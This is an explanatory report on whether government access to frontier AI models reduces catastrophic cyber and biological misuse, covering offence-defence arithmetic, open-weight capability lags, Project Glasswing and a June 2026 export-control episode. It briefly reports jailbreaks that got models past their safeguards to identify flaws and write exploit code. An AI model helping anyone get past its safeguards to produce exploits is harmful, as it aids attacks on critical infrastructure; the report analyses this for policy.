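# Does giving governments frontier AI for cyber defence and biosecurity reduce catastrophic misuse?

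## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise reports and work through problems in biochemistry. Governments have begun to use frontier models in national security work, and some of the companies that build them argue that this use makes catastrophic misuse less likely. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or to disable systems that a society depends on. The argument mostly concerns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, hospitals and banks whose failure would cause wide harm) and the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen.

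The evidence of danger is more direct for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyberattacks. It also describes how several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon.

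### Why the same skills help both sides

Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break in or cause damage. An attacker who finds one writes an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw. A defender who finds it writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Both search in much the same way, by reading the code, guessing where its author made a mistake and testing the guess. A model that gets good at finding vulnerabilities therefore becomes more useful to both attackers and defenders who have access to it.

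Such a capability is usually called dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, justified Project Glasswing by arguing that what makes a model dangerous in the wrong hands also makes it valuable for finding and fixing flaws. The programme gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and held back from general release. According to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026), American intelligence officials were soon discussing how such tools might help both friendly and adversary forces.

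Attack and defence overlap less in biology. Knowing how a virus infects cells helps both vaccine designers and weapon makers, but the defender's job does not mirror the attacker's. Defenders first have to detect the outbreak through biosurveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data for signs of disease. One method is metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and so can find unknown pathogens as well as known ones. Defenders then have to develop, make and deliver a medical countermeasure, which is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test used against a biological threat. A software patch can reach a million computers overnight, though it protects only those whose owners install it, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured and then given to people who are willing to take it.

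### The claim at full strength

OpenAI makes the claim in its broadest form. Its principles for national security partnerships argue that democracies "should not be left without" powerful AI, which their governments need both to govern the technology and to defend against threats to national security, critical infrastructure and public safety, including threats that AI itself intensifies. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) identifies cyber defence and biological security as areas where AI can give defenders a meaningful advantage. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) adds earlier detection of threats to the benefits and also calls for better-equipped oversight bodies.

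The need to govern AI is a good reason for officials to understand these models, but it is separate from reducing misuse, because understanding a model does not by itself stop an attack.

Anthropic's version of the claim depends more on timing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first because it expected many other models to gain the ability to build sophisticated exploits. They report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI, by contrast, thinks it is a mistake to treat such systems as too dangerous for widespread defensive use, or to keep them for a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). The first of the five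 pillars in OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan is "democratizing cyber defense", and the company has promised to extend its programme of vetted access to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Governments are large customers for AI models, so the developers' claims about the benefits need to be checked against results.

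Both companies are practising differential access, which means shaping who can use a capable model, and with what support, so that defenders gain more than attackers. They differ over how widely to grant access. Government access can vary just as widely, from narrow defensive access to broad national-security deployment. Narrow defensive access means that named teams use a model for named protective tasks, within limits set by contract, law or technical controls. Broad national-security deployment means that models are generally available across military and intelligence agencies for all their missions. Proponents' examples are nearly all defensive, but the term "national security" covers much more.

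Officials have made a more modest case. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence beyond what industry anticipates, and they write that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They argue that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same. However, they address business leaders and do not ask that governments receive frontier models.

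The strongest case that can be built from these statements is roughly as follows. Capabilities spread, so attackers will sooner or later have models that find and exploit flaws, whatever law-abiding users do. Withholding such models from a government therefore leaves fewer defenders with access to them but does not stop attackers. A government is also an unusual defender because it runs hospitals and military networks, can arrest people, and holds threat intelligence (information about who is attacking, by what methods and against which targets) that companies cannot lawfully collect. An hour of a model's work may therefore provide more protection there than almost anywhere else.

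### Access is not protection

Sceptics reply that having a model does not by itself protect anyone, and some of their best evidence comes from people who want defenders to use AI. "Success will not come from having the most tools," the NSA and its partner agencies write. They recommend steps that they say are not new: expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with equipment that its maker no longer supports, restrict who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. The joint letter on collective cyber defence that OpenAI has published calls for wider trusted access, but also for governments to fund essential services that lack the staff or budget to act. A model might list 300 flaws in a water utility's control system, but the utility would not be safe if its only technician had no time to fix them.

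For access to reduce misuse, four things have to happen in order:

1. A government gets the model, on terms and on networks that let the right people use it.
2. Those people turn it into a working tool. They connect it to source code, network logs or laboratory data, and they learn to tell its real findings from its false ones.
3. Somebody acts on what the tool finds. Often this is a different organisation, such as a software company that must write a patch or a hospital that must install it.
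4. An attack that would have succeeded fails.

The claim holds only if every step works. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), all four would succeed about 41% of the time. The last step is also the hardest to observe. The number of flaws found is evidence about step 2, and the number of patches installed is evidence about step 3. Both numbers can include flaws that no attacker would ever have used, and fixing those prevents no attacks.

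Defensive uplift is the measurable improvement in a defender's results from having a model rather than not having it. But software makers, banks, security firms and the volunteers who maintain open-source code can have frontier models whatever governments do. If a software company uses one to repair an operating system, every ministry that runs the system benefits, even if the government has no access to the model. The right comparison is therefore with a world in which private defenders have the model and the government does not. This comparison reduces the share of the improvement attributed to government access where private defenders already provide good coverage. It may increase that share where they lack access or incentive, such as in classified networks, software written for a single agency, or a rural utility that no security firm can profitably serve.

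### Counting gains and losses together

A simple formula puts the gains and the dangers on one scale:

**Expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage when one does**

Defence can lower any of the three factors. Arrests and deterrence reduce the number of attempts, patches reduce the chance of success, and early detection of an outbreak reduces the damage. Government access can also raise the factors. Someone may steal the model from a government network, an insider may misuse it, or others may obtain a tool that an agency built for its own operations.

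The figures in the table are invented and show only how the arithmetic behaves. Damage per successful attack stays the same throughout.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private defenders have the model, government does not | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | – |
| Government has it too | 10 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 25% lower |
| Government has it, and leaked capability causes 2 extra attempts | 12 | 1.5% | 0.18 | 10% lower |
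| Government has it, and leaked capability causes 4 extra attempts | 14 | 1.5% | 0.21 | 5% higher |

The break-even point is three and a third extra attempts. If access cuts the chance of success by a fraction *r*, attempts can rise by *r*/(1 − *r*) before access does net harm. A 25% cut allows a 33% rise, but a 5% cut allows only about 5%, or half an extra attempt in ten, so a small defensive gain leaves very little room for leaks. The margin is smaller still if the leak also makes attackers more capable. Twelve attempts with a 1.8% chance of success each give 0.216 expected successes, which is worse than the starting point.

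Here too, the wrong comparison can overstate the effect of government access. Suppose that an attempt's chance of success was 3% when no defender had the model, 2% once private defenders had it, and 1.5% once the government also had it. An agency could truthfully report that the risk per attempt had halved since AI arrived, but its own access would account for only a third of that fall.

The formula can mislead because damage varies enormously between attacks. A government could prevent a thousand ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's files until the victim pays) and hardly change the expected loss from catastrophes if it fails to stop the one attack that blacks out a region.

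### What happens when both sides improve

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. AI lowers costs for both, and it is not obvious which side gains more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of software vulnerabilities, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

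In a simplified example for software, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can exploit only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, on average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 9 flaws when *p* is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Better AI models that raise *p* for both sides therefore first increase the number of exploitable flaws, then reduce it to almost none, because the defender finds and patches nearly all of them.

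That curve falls to zero only if every flaw the defender finds gets patched. Suppose patches reach only a share *f* of those flaws, so that the attacker keeps 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*). With *f* at 80%, the attacker still has 20 usable flaws even when both sides find every flaw. With *f* at 50% or less, the curve never turns down, so each improvement in the models, shared equally, helps the attacker. This illustrates the sceptics' point about access and protection. The calculation also leaves out the flaws that new code introduces. It probably applies poorly to biology, where defenders have no finite list of possible pathogens to work through.

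### The head start, and how long it lasts

The example so far has assumed that attackers and defenders are equally skilled. Proponents are betting that defenders will be ahead, at least for a while. This head start lasts from defenders' first use of a capability until attackers have access to an equivalent one. In the toy program, if every patch is installed, a defender who finds 90% of the flaws while the attacker finds 10% leaves on average one usable flaw instead of nine. The head start is temporary, but patched flaws stay patched, so the protection gained during it can last after it ends.

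Researchers estimate the head start by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters. A closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy, and whoever downloads it can remove many of the safeguards. Attackers in general therefore have a closed model's capabilities by the time an open-weight model matches it, if not sooner.

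On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The estimate, published in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), uses an index that combines scores from several tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That put it above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

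In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a somewhat shorter lag for an earlier generation of models. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, the open-weight GLM-5.2 of June 2026 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls during the attack lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber skills to a closed model from February.

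AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. Epoch AI's later figure is slightly longer, but the two groups use different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown again. Four to seven months is a fair summary for cybersecurity in 2026. The lag in general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December for the best open-weight model.

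There is some disagreement about whether the head start from Project Glasswing is already over. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's index still puts the model five points below Mythos Preview, but a gap that small is not much to rely on for defence. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

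Capabilities that arrive later also tend to cost less to use, which allows more attempts. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the older closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

The six-month lag is an average across very different attackers. A criminal group that relies on downloadable models may wait that long, or longer if it lacks the hardware or skill to use them. A state that trains its own models or steals someone else's may not have to wait at all.

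A government's head start begins only when it first uses the model, which can't happen before release unless the developer grants early access. An agency that takes four months to approve a model and connect it to its systems has two or three months left on Epoch AI's figure, and none at the lower end of AISI's range.

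## What access have governments been given, and can they depend on it?

Most of what is publicly known about when governments received frontier models, and on what terms, comes from anonymous officials, who use "access" to mean several arrangements. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* lists three: an agency can use a model through a service the company controls, run a version inside a government computing environment, or receive the model only for security testing.

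A company that runs the model on its own service can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to US federal customers this way in late summer 2026, through a business service approved under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud products. A version that runs inside a government environment can work on classified material, but the company usually sees less of how it is used.

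Access for testing covers two activities. A red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weak points, can use the model to probe a classified network so that the network's owners can fix any weak points it finds. Government researchers may instead test the model itself, as CAISI and AISI do, to learn how dangerous it is, but this doesn't fix any vulnerabilities.

### Who had Mythos Preview, and when

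Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company had been briefing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps American banks, power plants and other infrastructure defend themselves. But later that month, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations that had access to the model.

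The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, had access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. It had access even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a contract dispute. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI, and CAISI was reportedly testing the model.

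Anthropic then proposed adding roughly 70 companies to the about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, but the White House refused. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and worried that more users could limit the government's own access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. If government use delays access for those 70 companies, the flaws they would have fixed in the meantime remain, which reduces the net benefit of government access.

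The wait for wider access was fairly short. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the American government and others, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many of them supply power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain software that other organisations rely on, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By 9 June Australia, Canada, the European Union, New Zealand and South Korea had all said that they had access, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The Free Press Journal also lists India, France, Germany and Japan as part of the expansion, but a country could be listed because a company there has the model, even if its government does not.

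CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet set clear parameters for using it, an official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By July, a CISA team was scanning government software with the model, according to anonymous sources cited in CPO Magazine.

### Did the defenders come last?

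Going by these dates, CISA, whose only job is defence, waited nine weeks longer than an agency that also breaks into foreign networks. Anthropic's researchers judged that the head start ended on 29 September. If so, it lasted 25 weeks, and CISA did not have the model for more than a third of that time.

There is too little evidence to conclude that the government put attack first. The NSA also has defensive duties, and most organisations with early access were scanning their own systems, as far as Axios could learn. CAISI and AISI, which do not carry out attacks, had the model in April, as did dozens of private defenders. CISA also had a possible substitute, since OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

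The reasons for the delay are uncertain. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may have made civilian agencies hesitate, though it did not stop the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. In early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies adopt Anthropic's new models despite the designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

CISA's own weakness seems a likelier cause. The agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and President Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. A source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributes his hostility toward the agency to a former director's statement that the 2020 election was secure. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's request. If it did, CISA mostly needs more staff and political support,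 and more generous terms from an AI company would not have helped much.

### The interruption of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the company received an export-control directive that required a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

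The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. An administration official told Axios that another company had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

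Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders made a similar argument. Nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote in an open letter that the company's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports the letter and the account of a senior White House official, who described export controls as a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

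The order concerned foreigners, but American agencies lost access as well. On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. NSA red teams, which had been using Mythos to test the agency's internal networks, also lost access because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The NSA may still have had earlier versions under older arrangements. The agency's loss of access looks like an unplanned side effect of the order.

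How much allies lost is harder to establish. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reports that many had spent months securing access to Mythos for government departments, banks and companies, then lost it overnight, with no exemption for the Five Eyes. *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate*, on the news site it-daily, says government agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand were among those that temporarily lost access. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government turned it off.

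But the directive covered only the two new models, and Anthropic said its others would stay available. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, lost access. CISA still had Mythos Preview the following week. Some of the confusion may come from the models' names and from Anthropic's offer on 9 June to upgrade Mythos Preview users to Mythos 5.

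The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

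In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

The interruption probably did little direct harm to defence. Defenders lost Mythos 5 after having it for three days, and the first of them got it back two weeks later. If the open letter was right that other models could do much the same work, they also had substitutes. A longer interruption could do much more harm if it came during a major attack and defenders had built their tools around one model.

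### Several suppliers, one gatekeeper

Buying from more than one company is a precaution that American policy already required. A national security directive issued on 5 June gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Later that summer, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He would not say which models the agency was using or whether any developer had provided an unreleased system.

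An executive order of 2 June gives the NSA a formal route to such systems. It invites developers to give the government qualifying models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary, and the order prohibits a mandatory licensing system. The White House has shared the testing framework only with selected companies, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

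The system may not be fully voluntary in practice. In June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. It released the model publicly in July. That month CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of early partners, under a programme called Gold Eagle. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) describes the planned programme as a central government body with authority over who gets new models.

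*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the government asked them to pause that work. This is evidence that the government oversees Google's research, but not that any agency uses Google's models for defence.

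A second supplier therefore protects an American agency against a technical failure or a quarrel with one company. Some Pentagon officials fear that Anthropic might not be available when the military needs it, which the company denies. In June, however, Anthropic was obeying a government order. The episode is good evidence that a government can accidentally cut off its own defenders, but not that suppliers abandon governments by choice. Washington could largely solve that problem for its own agencies by exempting them from such orders in advance. Running the model on government computers would make it harder for a company to switch off, but would not help if the agency itself were ordered to stop using it.

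Allied governments cannot write their own exemption, and a second American supplier leaves them subject to the same authorities in Washington.

### What allies can do about it

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask whether such countries should build "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under national control. They compare frontier models to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

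Repeating that with frontier AI would be far harder. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other country is on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently. They recommend a mix of cheaper measures and give rough costs for them. The last column gives an assessment of how each measure would fare if the events of June 2026 happened again.

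| Option | Rough cost | In a repeat of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model at home | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027 | Access continues, but almost no country can do this |
| Negotiate guarantees of access | Mainly diplomatic concessions | Works only if Washington keeps its promise |
| Run open-weight or licensed models on national computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Open-weight models keep working; licensed American ones might not |
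| Adapt open-weight models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | They keep working, but attackers have similar models |
| Train staff and test models independently | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Does not restore access, but helps in choosing a substitute |

Open-weight models are the only affordable option that no foreign government can switch off once they are on a country's own machines, but they give no head start over attackers. They were also far behind the best closed models in July 2026, when AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code would run, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 cases on average. GLM-5.3 had narrowed the gap by October.

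Much defensive work does not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. Losing access to frontier models would matter most to teams trying to find unknown flaws before attackers do.

Open-weight models have political risks too. In July there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese ones, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the models themselves rather than rely on a download site or hosting company. Countries also need enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips working together.

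Britain, a wealthy ally, has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and AISI gives it some of the best model testing in the world. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mostly diplomatic, because it cannot buy continuous access to American models on its own. They want allies to seek published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, and exemptions for allied defenders. G7 leaders discussed a similar "trusted partners" framework in June, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in the newsletter aspicts.

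June 2026 may have been an aberration, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case. They argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The reports about Gold Eagle and the rejected models strengthen this argument, although neither case involved cutting off an ally that already had access.

They also warn countries with little money against neglecting ordinary security, arguing that a pound spent on protecting critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more today than a pound spent on training a model. Training is a fairly weak alternative to compare against, since hardly any ally needs to train a frontier model. Paying for access to someone else's costs much less, and whether it is worth the money depends largely on how many of the flaws the model finds get fixed.

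## Can AI fix software flaws faster than attackers can use them?

By May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a free library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that devices use to recognise genuine websites, and make a fake bank page look real. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw. But the library runs in cars, household gadgets and industrial control systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, and each stays vulnerable until somebody installs the new version.

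Fixing a vulnerability takes six steps. Someone discovers it, confirms that it is real and reports it to the program's maintainer (the person or team who looks after the code). The maintainer writes a patch and releases it, and then users install it. AI has made discovery much faster. It helps unevenly with confirmation, reporting and patching, and has helped least with installation.

### From discovery to installation

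Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found flaws in well-defended programs (Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux) and combined them into working attacks. Most of these attacks needed little or no action by the device's owner.

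A finding is only a candidate until people confirm it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. The model can speed this up by demonstrating the flaw. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains the OpenSSL encryption library, says that when a report has a real exploit attached, "that's basically job done for an engineer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Even so, by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

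Findings are confirmed faster than they are reported to maintainers. Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) lists 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed, but only 1,862 that had gone to maintainers after confirmation. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic blames limited capacity for many others. It had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything at once. Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is also meant to coordinate reports like these.

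Machines had already shown they could do the next step, writing the patch. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Teams then began to release their systems as open-source software, and the organisers offered a further $1.4 million for getting them to work in software that critical infrastructure relies on.

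In the contest, a patch counted if the flaw could no longer be triggered and the program still passed its tests. A maintainer must also make sure the patch doesn't break other programs that depend on the code, and will have to support it for years. Reviewing, testing and releasing patches still takes time. A shortage of machine-written patches probably isn't the main thing delaying maintainers, since Anthropic now sends a proposed patch with its reports where it can.

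In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. That average probably understates the usual time, because it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. The project was about six weeks old, so the slowest patches could hardly have been counted yet.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The headline figure of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities consists mainly of flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software. Outsiders can check very little of that, but they can follow the open-source part of the project, in which Anthropic itself scans public code and reports what it finds.

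Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found 90.6% valid. That rate does not cover the other 16,817 findings, which the model rated less serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

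Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they get before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Some patch without announcing it, so Anthropic misses some fixes. The project was also adding work to an already overloaded system.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. A public ledger partly addresses his objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and reveals the finding itself later. Anyone can then check that the description has not changed in the meantime, though the hash can't show that the flaw was real or important.

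The later figures make it possible to test Anthropic's first reason.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed, on Anthropic's ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Patched (dashboard) as a share of reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |

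The May figure of 97 is higher than 75 because it includes flaws of every severity. The share patched tripled over the summer, so some of the early shortfall arose because maintainers needed more time. The share then fell because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports in ten weeks. Between 22 May and 2 November, the models produced about 91 new candidates a day, Anthropic reported about 21, and maintainers patched about three.

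### Why the counts of fixes disagree

The sharpest outside reviews come from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed findings on the ledger in September, under 1% of the 26,153 that the models had produced, and noticed that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. VulnCheck's November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found 217 marked fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed.

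The two counts measure different things. Anthropic's dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a patch has since appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company reveals a flaw's project and type on the ledger only when the disclosure window closes. Many patched flaws therefore seem to stay on the ledger for some time before Anthropic marks them fixed.

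That delay explains only part of the gap. By November all 421 of the earlier patches were more than two months old, and Anthropic usually published the details 45 days after a patch, yet the ledger still listed only 217 fixes. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and has admitted to publishing some serious flaws late. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs (entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic, about twice as many as the fixes in the ledger. The ledger is therefore a poor guide to how fast maintainers work. It shows patching almost stopping in September, but the dashboard shows a fairly steady three or so patches a day since May.

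Both counts leave out flaws that partners fix in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Microsoft or Cisco can use the model to find a flaw and patch it quietly, so it never appears in Anthropic's public figures. The dashboard could also overstate Anthropic's contribution, since a patch released after Anthropic reports a flaw might have been prompted by someone else's report.

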